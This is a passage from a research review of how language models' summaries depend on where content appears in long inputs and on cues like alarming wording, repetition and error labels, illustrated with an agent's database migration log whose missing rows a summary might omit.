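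SUnsET is a training set of 2,352 artificial documents with questions, summaries and supporting passages. Each document has six sections that make sense separately. One version of each model was fine-tuned on the sections in their natural order, and another on the same sections shuffled. This comparison is cleaner than An and colleagues' because the training data for the two versions differs only in section order.

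They tested five open models on science fiction stories, European human rights judgments, large collections of synthetic conversations and news, and computer science papers. Average input lengths ranged from about 5,200 to 93,000 tokens. They located the important content by matching sentences from the reference summaries to the sources. This content was spread evenly in three of the four test sets, but in the judgments more of it came near the end.

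Wright and colleagues found that before fine-tuning, every model took too little evidence from the middle. GPT-4o mini, which they tested only without fine-tuning, took a large share from near the start. The reference content was spread evenly, so this pattern is hard to defend as a sensible response to the documents. Fine-tuning on text in its natural order made models take more evidence overall but didn't reduce the bias much. Fine-tuning on shuffled text spread the evidence more evenly in some models, especially Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The size of this gain is uncertain because the paper shows evenness only in histograms. Wright and colleagues also split texts that exceeded a model's limit, so a passage's position in the document wasn't always its position in the model's input.

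The cost of shuffling is easier to quantify. This table gives the percentage of evidence sentences that matched the source word for word:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Natural order | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.0 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.6 | 52.8 | 33.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9 | 78.4 | 54.5 |
| Mistral Nemo | 5.5 | 82.2 | 72.4 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 5.8 | 33.8 | 29.3 |

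Both kinds of training improved copying, but shuffling improved it less for every model. The two Llama models whose evidence became noticeably more evenly distributed also lost the most accuracy relative to training without shuffling. Llama 3.1 8B produced almost the same number of evidence sentences after either kind of training, but its quotations were less exact after shuffling.

Citation quality usually followed the same pattern. Wright and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge how relevant each passage was to the sentence that cited it, and they counted sentences without citations against the model. On the stories, Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.2 out of 100 before fine-tuning, 35.2 after natural-order training and 29.4 after shuffled training. Mixtral was an exception, scoring 30.5 after natural-order training and 32.9 after shuffled training.

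Drawing evidence more evenly from across the text didn't reliably improve the summaries. Wright and colleagues describe the improvement in summary quality as uniform, but their results include several declines. On the stories, Llama 3.2 3B's relevance score fell from 4.39 out of 5 to 4.22 with natural-order training and 3.84 with shuffling, while Mistral Nemo's rose from 4.27 to 4.43 and 4.53. GPT-4o mini gave these scores too, and they rate each summary as a whole, so they don't show whether the summaries included more events from the middle.

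### Recalibrating attention by position

Hsieh and colleagues tried to correct the bias without any further training. Their method, attention calibration, estimates how much attention a position attracts regardless of what is there. They assume that the attention a document receives at position k has two main parts:

attention(document, k) = relevance(document) + bias(k) + noise

To estimate the bias, they put the same filler document at each position and record the attention it receives. Subtracting this amount leaves a calibrated score:

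r(k) = attention(document, k) − attention(filler, k)

The filler's own relevance is the same everywhere, so it doesn't affect the comparison between documents. The method then rescales the attention on every token i in document k:

new weight(i) = original weight(i) × s(k) / attention(document, k) × C

Here s(k) is the document's share after a softmax over all the calibrated scores, and C keeps the total attention unchanged. The temperature t controls how strongly the softmax favors the highest scores.

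Suppose the first document receives attention of 0.00020 per token and the filler receives 0.00018 in the same position, while a document in the middle receives 0.00012 and the filler 0.00005. The first document has more raw attention, but after the filler's attention is subtracted, its calibrated score is only 0.00002, compared with 0.00007 for the middle one. With the researchers' temperature of 0.00005, the middle document ends up with about 2.7 times the attention of the first.

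In question answering with 20 documents, calibration raised Vicuna's accuracy from 47.3 to 56.2 percent when the answer was in the tenth document. Accuracy fell from 71.9 to 66.4 percent when the answer came first, so the average over the tested positions rose by only 1.5 points. Another model, Tulu, gained 7.6 points on average. Both models have seven billion parameters and are now dated. Calibration also needs extra passes through the model for each position, which would require a lot of computation for a log with hundreds of steps.

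Later work on search suggests that calibration reduces positional bias but does not remove it. *Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval* (2026) reports better retrieval of information from late in a passage, with little change in overall effectiveness. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) measured how well document rankings agreed after the input order changed, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was at most 0.285 without calibration and roughly doubled with it, so much of the dependence on order remained.

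Hsieh and colleagues tested calibration only on question answering. Wright and colleagues cite it as a possible, more targeted alternative to shuffling, but didn't test it. A question gives the model something specific to match, whereas "summarize this log" doesn't single out the row count at step 140. If that line attracts no more attention than filler would at the same position, calibration can't give it more weight than filler.

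## Position effects measured in summaries

The phrase "lost in the middle" comes from a question-answering experiment in *Lost in the Middle: How Language Models Use Long Contexts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). Later researchers looked for the same effect in summaries of news articles, scientific papers and government reports, which are quite unlike agent logs. Their results are less consistent than the phrase suggests.

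### Moving the answer to a question

Liu and colleagues took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google. They gave each model a question with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages, only one of which contained the answer. A search system picked the other passages for their relevance, so they looked plausible. The researchers then moved the answer passage and recorded how often the model answered correctly. With 20 passages, the percentages for three of the models were:

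| Position of the answer | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8 | 57.2 | 53.8 | 55.4 | 63.2 |
| LongChat-13B | 68.6 | 57.4 | 55.3 | 52.5 | 55.0 |
| Claude 1.3 | 59.9 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 57.2 | 60.1 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 56.1 percent of questions correctly with no passages, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. The inputs with passages were only about 3,000 tokens long, but the effect of position already varied between models. Claude 1.3's accuracy was nearly the same at every position, while LongChat's barely recovered when the answer was near the end. The smallest Llama 2 model was more accurate only when the answer was near the end.

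The curve for question answering kept its shape when Liu and colleagues told the models that the passages were in random order, and it hardly changed when they put the question both before and after the passages.

### Why summaries are harder to test

There is no single correct summary of a text, so researchers need another way to decide which parts of the source matter. They usually compare against a reference summary, often written by a person. They also have to trace each summary sentence to its source passage, which is difficult when the model has reworded everything.

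Many documents put their main points at the start, so a good summary of a news article should draw heavily on its opening. *Revisiting Zero-Shot Abstractive Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Chhabra, Askari and Mohapatra, 2024) therefore defines position bias as *unfairly* prioritizing some parts of the input. In practice, this means comparing the parts of the document that a model's summary draws on with those that a reference summary draws on, rather than with an even spread across the document.

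Moving one fact also tests only part of what a summary must do. *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs* (2026) makes this distinction for video. Earlier tests moved a piece of evidence and asked about it, but a summary of several videos should cover them all evenly, regardless of their order.

### Where the content comes from

In *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models*, Ravaut, Sun and colleagues (2023) examined summaries by six models on ten datasets. They matched each pair of adjacent words in a summary to its position in the source. The reference summaries were biased toward the start of the source in eight of the ten datasets, and the models' summaries were more strongly biased toward it.

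Some of these models could read only 2,000 to 4,000 tokens, so they never received the end of a long document. Ravaut and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the text that fit in each model's window, and matched whole sentences by their shared words. In this analysis, the first and last tenths of the visible text supplied far more of the summary than the parts between. Every model they tested showed a clear U-shape on medical papers and screenplays. Because the windows ended at different points in the same document, the content at those points is a less likely explanation for the rise at the end.

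The quality of the summaries also depended somewhat on where the important content appeared in the source text. On the long datasets, Ravaut and colleagues correlated the average position of this content with ROUGE-2, which measures how many word pairs a summary shares with a reference summary. The average correlation was −0.10 for GPT-3.5 and −0.32 for Mistral-7B, so summaries tended to score lower when the important content came later. Results were more mixed for scores that don't use a reference.

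In a controlled test, each model received one relevant document among four or six unrelated ones and was told to summarize only the document labeled as relevant. Scores dropped when that document was neither first nor last. Xgen-7B and Mistral-7B did best with it at the start, Flan-UL2 with it at the end, and the Llama 2 models and GPT-3.5 with it at either end. GPT-3.5 rated its own summaries as equally coherent wherever the document appeared, but less informative and less well supported when it was in the middle. If those grades are right, a reader couldn't detect the problem from the writing. Because the label and the instruction tell the model what to look for, the test partly measures retrieval.

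Ravaut and colleagues conclude that models "largely ignore the middle", but another of their experiments counts against this. They gave models either the first and last documents of a set alone, or the full set with everything between those two replaced by random documents. If models ignored the middle, both inputs should give the same result. On sets of five news articles, Llama-2-7B kept 91 percent of its normal performance with the two documents alone and 78 percent with random ones between them, so the irrelevant text did affect the summaries.

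*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) argues that "lost in the middle" is not a reason to delete the middle of a long input. A model that uses the middle badly may still use some of it, but it has no chance of using a relevant fact that has been deleted. Deleting the middle of the migration log would remove step 140.

### Errors in each part of the source

A summary can draw on the middle of a document and still describe it wrongly. Wan, Vig and colleagues studied these errors in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*. They used six datasets:

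| Dataset | Material | Parts per input | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiXScience | Scientific abstracts | 5 | 805 |
| PubMed | Sections of medical papers | 5 | 2,850 |
| MultiNews | News articles | 5 | 4,926 |
| ArXiv | Sections of scientific papers | 5 | 5,826 |
| DiverseSumm | News articles on one event | 10 | 7,562 |
| SummHay | Large document collections | 100 | 87,913 |

The researchers tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and two Mixtral models on the first five datasets, using 100 examples from each. For SummHay, they reused existing summaries by GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

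They checked the summaries with MiniCheck, a smaller model that estimates whether a document supports a sentence. Checking a whole summary against each document would give misleading results. Suppose a summary has five sentences, each accurately reporting a different one of five documents. Each document supports only one sentence, so the summary would appear to be only 20 percent faithful to each document, even though it contains no errors.

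Wan and colleagues avoided this by scoring each sentence s against every document d and keeping only the highest score:

support(s) = max over d of M(d, s)

Here M is MiniCheck's score. The document with the highest score is taken as the sentence's source, and its position is the one used. All five sentences in the example would then score close to 1, so no position would look worse than another.

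This measure misses omissions because it scores only sentences that appear in the summary. An invented sentence may also match every document poorly, which makes its assigned position nearly arbitrary. Wan and colleagues repeated the analysis with a separate model trained to align summary sentences with their sources and found the same general trends.

On ArXiv, PubMed and MultiNews, most models were less faithful to the middle than to the beginning and end. On MultiXScience, which had the shortest inputs, they mainly favored the start. On DiverseSumm, faithfulness across positions was closer to a straight line, perhaps because the prompt explicitly asked for a synthesis across articles. On SummHay, GPT-4o and Claude Opus were less faithful to the middle, while Gemini 1.5 Pro was more faithful to the middle but less faithful on average than the other two.

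### Moving the important documents

These curves compare different documents, and the ones in the middle might simply be harder to summarize. Wan and colleagues therefore changed the order. They ranked the documents in each input by their similarity to the reference summary, then placed the most important ones first, in the middle or last. GPT-4o wrote a new summary for each order. DiverseSumm has no reference summaries, so they left it out. The faithfulness scores were:

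| Dataset | Original order | Important first | Important in middle | Important last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv | 91.3 | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed | 91.3 | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews | 92.2 | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience | 70.1 | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay | 73.5 | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

Only MultiNews and MultiXScience showed the usual pattern, with the lowest score when the important documents were in the middle. Scores on ArXiv and PubMed were highest with that arrangement. On SummHay, scores were nearly four points higher with the important documents in the middle than at the start, and much higher still with them at the end.

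Wan and colleagues write that GPT-4o was generally most faithful when the documents were in their original order or when the important ones came first. But in their results, putting the important documents first never scored best among the three arrangements.

The ArXiv differences are under one point across 100 papers, so they may well be noise. Reordering the sections of a scientific paper also breaks its argument, which could affect the summary for reasons unrelated to positional bias. Reordering news articles or separate abstracts doesn't have this problem, and the eight-point spread on MultiXScience is more convincing. The 21.9-point gap between first and last on SummHay is larger still, and runs opposite to lead bias.

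### The effect of longer inputs

Wan and colleagues suspect that models shift their attention toward the end of the input as it gets longer. To test this, they had each model summarize a growing number of documents, starting with one, and checked each summary against the documents it covered. On PubMed and ArXiv, faithfulness fell at first and rose again after a certain length. The researchers suggest that the models may switch to concentrating on later documents. On MultiXScience, faithfulness mostly declined, and on MultiNews it rose for most models.

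The rise could have other causes. Each added document is another place where MiniCheck might find support for a sentence, so the highest score can increase even if the model writes no more accurately. The last section of a scientific paper is also usually its conclusion, which is easy to summarize. The experiment also left out SummHay, the only dataset with really long inputs.

Retrieval tests on longer inputs give the idea some support. *HELMET* (2024) reports results for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, with the target at six evenly spaced depths. Models generally did best when the target was near the end. In long inputs, they often found a target in the middle more reliably than one at the start, matching the order of the SummHay scores. Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh also describe earlier work in which primacy was strongest when the relevant content was in the first half of the window,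 while recency dominated in longer inputs.

The direction of position bias seems to depend on the task and the model as well as on length. *Lost-in-the-Later* reports that models tended to overlook later material when they answered open-ended questions, a task closer to summarization than finding a single fact is.

### The first of several news articles

Even a fairly recent model can favor the start of a short input. For *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization*, Ma (2025) collected 40 sets of three news articles about abortion. Each set had one article supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral, all of similar length. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set in all six possible orders, so every article appeared equally often in every position.

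Ma compared each overview with its three source articles using BERTScore, which matches words by meaning and context. The overviews were closest to whichever article came first, regardless of its stance. The second and third positions didn't differ detectably, so there was no sign of a dip in the middle or a recency effect. Position explained about 7 percent of the variation in scores for the supportive and neutral articles and 4 percent for the opposing ones.

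ROUGE-L and SummaC (a measure of factual support) showed no significant effect after correction for multiple tests. Ma suggests that the model adopts the vocabulary and argument of the first article without taking more facts from it. This is plausible, but the scores don't test it directly, because BERTScore measures general similarity without identifying what the two texts share.

In contrast, *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026) reports that input order had minimal effects on summaries of political news by 13 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Its measures cover how evenly a summary represents political sides, which people or organizations it includes and how favorably it describes them. These measures might miss the shift in framing that Ma proposes, or Gemini 2.5 Flash might be more sensitive to order than the 13 models. Ma tested only one model on one topic, so the two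 studies don't settle which explanation is right.

Conversations resemble agent logs more than news articles do, since they also record a sequence of turns. Sun, Delphin-Poulat and colleagues built a test, *PoSum-Bench*, from meetings, casual chats and customer service exchanges in English and French. They say models often overemphasize the beginning or end of a conversation and neglect the middle. But conversations rarely include thousands of lines of test output, as agent logs can, so this is only a partial guide to logs.

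### The case against a lost middle

In *Not Lost After All*, Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the apparent bias comes from poor matching between summaries and sources. Counting shared word pairs works badly when a model rephrases. In XSum, a set of very short news summaries, more than 80 percent of the summaries' word pairs don't appear in the article.

They used a cross-encoder instead. This is a model that reads a summary sentence and a source sentence together and scores how similar they are in meaning. For each summary sentence, their method works as follows:

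1. Score the sentence against every sentence in the source.
2. Rank the scores and find the largest drop between neighbors.
3. Keep the source sentences above that drop, provided they also score more than half a standard deviation above the average.
4. If none qualifies, keep the highest-scoring one.

Professional annotators had already marked which source sentences contributed to the summary in 2,000 article-summary pairs. On XSum, 78 percent of the sentences that the cross-encoder selected were correct, compared with 50 percent for word-pair matching. Word-pair matching also attributed too little content to the start of the article and too much to the end. These errors are a serious problem for the older measurements, at least on short news.

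Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues then applied the method to summaries by five models, including GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B, and found no U-shape. On short news and chats, the models drew on somewhat later content than human summarizers did. On CNN/DailyMail news, for example, the average position was 0.32 for people and between 0.36 and 0.42 for the models, where 0 is the start of the article and 1 is the end.

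They also joined two documents in both possible orders. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the order changed how many sentences a model used from the same document, and models usually used more when it came second. GPT-3.5 used 4.03 sentences from a CNN/DailyMail article when it came first and 4.77 when it came second. The researchers call these effects modest, but the GPT-3.5 difference is an 18 percent increase with no change in content. They put more weight on their finding that the models mostly chose sentences from the same places within each document. This is reassuring about how models select content inside a document, but a test with only two documents can't show whether models neglect documents in the middle.

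On longer texts, their results partly agree with those of Ravaut and colleagues. Some models took too much from the beginning and end of scientific papers. Mistral took 38 percent of its content from the first section, compared with 27 percent in the reference summaries. On government reports, GPT-3.5 matched the references almost exactly.

Their strongest claim concerns Multi-News, a collection of news articles grouped by event. The median position of the content that models used was mostly around 0.45, which they interpret as successful use of the middle of the input. A median can't show this, because a summary that took half its content from the first tenth of the input and half from the last tenth would also have a central median.

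The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic in the same results provides a better argument. It measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so it compares their whole shapes. The extreme summary just described would score 0.4 against an even spread. Four of the five models scored between 0.022 and 0.028 against the reference summaries, which makes a strong preference for both ends unlikely unless the references share it. The fifth model, Mistral, scored 0.216.

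There is still reason for caution because Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues checked their method against human annotations only on short news. A long document contains many more similar sentences that the cross-encoder could confuse. Wrong matches scattered across the text would flatten a U-shape. The same errors would affect the reference summaries, so they could make the models' summaries look more like human ones than they are.

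### How both sides could be right

Studies that disagree about position effects often measure different things. Suppose a person and a model each summarize a document in ten sentences, with four about the start, three about the middle and three about the end, but two of the model's sentences about the middle are wrong. The method of Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues would correctly find no difference in position between the two summaries, and the method of Wan and colleagues would correctly find a clear dip in accuracy for the middle.

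In the migration summary, "ran the copy commands" would count as content from the middle of the log and is also faithful, so neither method would detect that the row count is missing.

Rahimi, Sajjad and colleagues describe the models' preferences as a rational adaptation to how documents are organized. Such preferences would help in summarizing scientific papers but could do harm with agent logs, which have no convention for where the decisive error appears.

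Errors in matching summaries to their sources don't explain all of the evidence that models neglect the middle. The models that Wright and colleagues tested neglected the middle even when they had to copy passages from the source, which largely removes the problem of matching paraphrases. However, the summaries answered a specific question, so the result may not hold for a general request to summarize.

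*Attribute or Abstain* (2024) predicted that models would neglect the middle of long documents when citing evidence. It found no positional bias in the choice of evidence, except on government reports, where models concentrated on the beginning. In the cross-encoder study, however, GPT-3.5 closely matched the references on government reports. The results for these reports therefore conflict even between studies that don't rely on word pairs.

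Older methods probably exaggerated how much short news summaries leave out from the middle of the source. Some loss in longer texts seems real, but it varies a lot by model and document. None of these studies justifies a single figure for the loss.

### Models in 2026

The newest models in these controlled tests of text summaries are Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3, both from 2025. Evidence on 2026 models comes mainly from retrieval and reasoning tests, which measure something narrower.

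The weakness in the middle still appears in those tests. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) compares accuracy on reasoning tasks placed in the middle of filler text with accuracy on tasks placed at the end. When the filler contained worked solutions, three of four newer model releases stayed within 6 percentage points of their end-position accuracy at 64,000 tokens. When the filler contained only questions, all four still did worse in the middle. Whether a model shows the weakness can therefore depend on the surrounding text, which makes its behavior on a log full of test output hard to predict.

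*Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) shows the familiar U-shaped accuracy curve, with a dip for middle passages, in three sizes of Qwen3 answering questions from a set of passages. Increasing attention to the middle passages raised accuracy there and, with careful tuning, flattened the curve. Applying the same increase to every passage could make the position effect slightly worse.

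Developers also publish long-context scores in system cards, the documents that describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's (2026) card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes scores from two tests, MRCR v2 and GraphWalks, neither of which involves writing a summary. In MRCR v2, a long conversation contains several identical requests, and the model has to reproduce the reply to one particular request. In GraphWalks, the model gets a list of connections between points and has to carry out an operation on them, such as a search.

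Scores on these tests can also get worse from one model to the next. According to the technology site All Things How, which reported figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the MRCR v2 score with eight identical requests changed as follows:

| Input length | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 tokens | 91.9% | 59.2% |
| 1 million tokens | 78.3% | 32.2% |

The same upgrade raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, from 80.8 to 87.6 percent. A better coding agent can therefore be worse at retrieving text from a long record. Both models now have successors, so these figures don't describe the newest models. The retrieval scores also combine all positions into one number, which hides any difference between the middle and the ends.

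The Oolong test is somewhat closer to summarization because it requires a model to combine information from labeled items across the whole input, but it still specifies what to combine. For the migration log, this would be like asking the model to compare row counts before and after every copy. A model might do that perfectly and still fail to mention the 458 missing orders when asked only to summarize the run.

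## Which events a model treats as important

When a model is asked for a general summary, it has to choose what matters, and its choice depends on content as well as position. An event might stand out because it is worded alarmingly, recurs, takes up a lot of space, carries a label such as "ERROR" or relates closely to the stated goal. Nearly all the evidence on these cues comes from news, stories, reviews, scientific texts and meetings, so we can only extrapolate to agent logs. There is some evidence on error labels from real system logs, but it doesn't cover summarization.

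### Ranking content by shortening the summary

A model summarizing a text in ten words must drop nearly everything, so what it keeps shows what it treats as most important. Trienes and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, used this idea to study 13 models, including versions of Llama and GPT-4o. The models summarized each text at lengths of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The texts were 200 abstracts of clinical trials, 185 related-work sections from computational linguistics papers and 106 discussion sections from astrophysics papers. Models with long context windows also summarized 90 meeting transcripts averaging about 10,800 words.

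To track the content, GPT-4o wrote questions that most texts of one type would answer, such as which treatment a trial tested. After the researchers merged duplicates, each type had 10 to 21 questions. Another model answered them from the full text and split each answer into separate claims. The score for a question is:

answerability = claims in the full answer that the summary supports / all claims in the full answer

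If the full answer has six claims and a 20-word summary supports three of them, the score is 0.5. Questions rank highest when even the shortest summaries can still answer them.

Even ten-word summaries of the trials included the topic and the patients' condition, while the study design and the statistical significance of the results mostly appeared in summaries of 100 words or more. Each model was also consistent about which claims it included. Across five summaries of the same text, agreement was about 0.80 for trials and 0.75 for the other texts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A model that leaves the row count out of a log summary once may therefore leave it out again when asked for another summary.

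Eighteen experts rated how important each question was from 1 to 5. The models rated the questions too, and the researchers converted the scores from the summaries to the same scale. These are three of their examples:

| Question | Models' summaries | Models' direct ratings | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What significant statistical results does the trial report? | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| What was the trial's main intervention? | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
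| What broader field does the astrophysics study address? | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The statistical results most closely resemble the row count, since both are short numerical details that determine how to read the rest. All three physicians gave the statistical results the top rating. The models also rated them highly when asked, but gave these results low priority in their summaries. A model's ratings are therefore a poor guide to what its summaries will include. GPT-4o's direct ratings correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.53, but its summaries correlated with them at only 0.25.

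The summaries' average correlation with the experts was 0.24, barely above the 0.22 of a baseline that chose content at random. But the experts also disagreed with each other: their average correlation was 0.60 for meetings and only 0.16 for astrophysics. They also rated questions in general, not what a summary of a particular text should contain. Still, the models matched the experts weakly even for meetings and trials, where the experts agreed most.

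### Alarming and emotional wording

Psychologists use a version of the telephone game to study what people remember and pass on. Each person retells the story they got from the previous one. In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) tried this with the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The model summarized a text, then summarized its own summary, then summarized the result. The researchers ran five of these chains in each of five experiments, using material from earlier studies of people.

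| Content the model kept more often | Compared with | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Threats (a shoe strap that can sprain ankles) | Other negative or neutral statements | 0.523 |
| Social events (an affair with a professor) | Nonsocial events (waking up late) | 0.321 |
| Negative events (sitting near a man with a cold) | Positive events (a move to business class) | 0.117 |
| Negative, social or biologically strange events in invented myths | Other content | 0.076 |
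| Behavior that fits gender stereotypes | Behavior that doesn't | 0.058 |

The coefficient is roughly the difference in the share of content that survived, so 0.117 is about 12 percentage points. The largest effect is also the hardest to interpret, because the shoe text mentioned a friend who wanted to buy the product, and a buyer should know about a risk of injury. The model may have kept the threat because it was relevant to the purchase, not because it sounded alarming. Negative statements that weren't threats had an advantage of only 0.070 over neutral ones.

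Most of the change happened in the first summary, so the preference doesn't depend on repeated retelling. But these results come from one old model and a few short texts. Later studies changed the experiment as well as the model. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) used chains of 50 steps and three different tasks. *Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) used chains of 100 steps in which Gemini 3.0 Flash had to pass on "the important parts" of each message.

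In one of their experiments, social media posts gave the same facts about a career change with different levels of emotion. The two most intense posts each lost more than three points on a seven-point intensity scale. In another, where the posts expressed different emotions, anger was still the main emotion in 94 percent of the angry posts after 100 steps, and anxiety in 96 percent of the anxious ones. The model then rewrote the final message for a human reader, and this single step reduced the figures to 59 and 27 percent, usually because the message became hopeful. An agent's summary for a manager is also written for a human reader, though a log contains far less emotion than these posts.

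Commercial summarizers also soften the tone of news. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, examined 41,331 summaries from Chrome, Edge and Perplexity Comet. On average, 34.8 percent of negative articles received more neutral summaries, while 8.8 percent of neutral articles received negative ones. For 56.1 percent of articles that expressed anger, the summary expressed less of it, while summaries added anger to 2.3 percent of the others. The corresponding figures for fear were 21.2 and 11.7 percent.

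These results don't directly contradict those of Acerbi and Stubbersfield, who measured which events summaries kept, not the tone of the text. A summary can include an outage and describe it calmly, as the migration summary does. But these results are a reason to doubt that emotional wording guarantees an event more attention. *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026), which examines summaries of life-story interviews, concludes that models don't give emotionally weighty events appropriate emphasis.

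A change in tone can also be hard to judge. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini label source texts and their summaries as positive, neutral or negative. Their framing-change rate is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's. The sources were 1,000 Amazon electronics reviews and 1,000 news interviews, each at most 4,000 tokens long.

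| Model | Reviews | Interviews |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 16.0% | 24.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.9% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14.5% | 21.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 34.5% | 26.2% |

The average is 21.86 percent, but few of these changes were reversals. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral. In interviews, changes from negative to neutral were somewhat more common than the opposite.

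A summary can get a different label from its source without being misleading. In one example from Alessa and colleagues, a reviewer likes a tablet's apps but is returning it because of poor storage. GPT-4o-mini labeled the review neutral and GPT-3.5's summary of it negative. The summary leaves out some of the praise but reports the decision to return the tablet, which is arguably the main point. Alessa and colleagues assume that such changes affect readers' decisions, but they didn't test this on people.

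### Repetition and length

Before large language models, researchers often used the distribution of words in a text to decide what was important. *The Power of Summary-Source Alignments* (2024) likewise assumes that repeated information seems more important, but doesn't test this. It reports that a statement in a Multi-News summary usually appears in only one or two of the source articles, so information doesn't have to be heavily repeated to be included, at least in news.

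*From Single to Multi* (2024) comes closer to a test, because some of its prompts asked for information shared by several news articles or conversations. It reports that models also summarized information that the documents did not share, so models don't reliably select repeated content even when the prompt asks for it.

Trienes and colleagues examined how common a topic is across many texts, rather than how often one event recurs within a text. Only 26 percent of their trial abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but when an abstract did, the summaries represented them consistently. This is mildly encouraging for rare events in logs, although trial reports have a recognized place for adverse effects.

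None of these experiments uses a text that repeats one event and mentions another only once, as a log does when an agent keeps retrying a connection. The way attention works gives some reason to expect repetition to affect the summary. If the migration outage fills 6,000 tokens and the line with the row count takes 20, equal weight on every token would give the outage 300 times as much attention in total. But a trained model could learn to discount repeated lines, so the outage might not dominate the summary.

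Two studies of length leave a similar gap. They compare inputs of different total length, so they don't show whether a long passage within an input gets more of the summary than a short one. *When Bigger Isn't Better* compares sets of news articles under 1,200 words with sets over 2,500. For most models, a measure of factual consistency fell by 0.04 to 0.06 in the longer sets, while a measure of similarity in meaning barely changed. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) reports that human summaries of scientific papers were more informative than those by models, by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the papers and 0.54 for the longest.

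### Error labels

Many programs print alarming words during normal operation, so a label such as "ERROR" doesn't always mean that an event is important. Java, for example, logs an "Allocation Failure" each time it does a routine memory cleanup. *Fault-Free Profiles and Decision-Level Training for Root Cause Analysis* (2026) reports that, in real system logs, a filter that looked for words such as "error" and "failure" flagged these cleanup messages on four servers in 82 to 87 percent of the periods when nothing was wrong. When the messages appeared during an incident, the server that wrote them was the root cause only 8 to 15 percent of the time.

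Keyword rules, not a language model, flagged these lines. The result shows that error labels are a poor guide to causes, but it doesn't show that models follow them. However, a pipeline that filters a log by keyword before summarizing it would keep the memory cleanups and could discard the short copy, which exited without an error.

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026) describes another mistake, in which a language model blames the component that reported a problem instead of the one that caused it. In its example, a web service logs an error from another service that it depends on, and the model names the web service as the root cause. The error label is accurate, but it is in the log of the service that showed the symptom.

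None of these studies compared summaries of the same log with and without "ERROR" added to an event, so we can only guess how the label affects what a model includes.

### Closeness to the stated goal

The goal given to a model should be the most useful cue, since it describes what the reader cares about. Trienes and colleagues recommend telling models explicitly which content to prioritize, but they tested only plain requests to summarize. In the decision summaries that Giannouris and colleagues studied, an institutional goal affected order and wording much more than the choice of facts.

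A general warning does little to stop a model from changing a text's tone. Alessa and colleagues told models not to omit any part of the text or alter its sentiment. For Llama 3 8B, this reduced the framing-change rate on interviews from 21.9 to 21.0 percent and raised it on reviews from 14.5 to 15.2 percent. The instruction didn't mention any particular kind of fact, so a more specific one, such as a request to report every mismatch in row counts, might work much better.

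An event's closeness to the goal can even hide a problem with it. The copy command at step 140 is central to the migration, so a summary will probably mention it. But after mentioning the copy, the model has no goal-related reason to include the row count unless it notices that the count is wrong.

### The cues in the migration log

The outage has most of the cues that might attract attention, while the missing rows have none:

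| Cue | Outage, step 60 | Missing rows, step 140 | Passing tests, step 298 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming wording | Yes | No | No |
| Repetition | Many retries | One line | Several similar results |
| Long output | Yes | No | Possibly |
| Explicit label | "ERROR" | None | "PASSED" |
| Clear link to the goal | Indirect | Only after comparing two numbers | Yes |

To identify step 140 as important, the model has to compare 9,412 with 9,870 and infer that the copy was incomplete and that the later tests wouldn't catch this. Identifying the outage as important takes no such reasoning, because it is logged as a failure.

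The outage might also displace the missing rows from the summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this effect with arguments about housing and campus speech. When two strong and two weak arguments appeared together, 25 percent of the strong arguments' key concepts survived the chain, compared with 14 percent for the weak ones. The gap was much smaller or absent when each argument appeared alone. One weak argument, about the environmental benefits of denser housing, kept 34 percent of its concepts when it appeared alone and 14 percent when it appeared with the others.

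They conclude that competition selectively harms weak arguments, but across all eight arguments, the difference between the losses of the weak and strong ones wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.13). The result also comes from political arguments rewritten 100 times, which is a very different task from summarizing a database migration once.

### Separating salience from position

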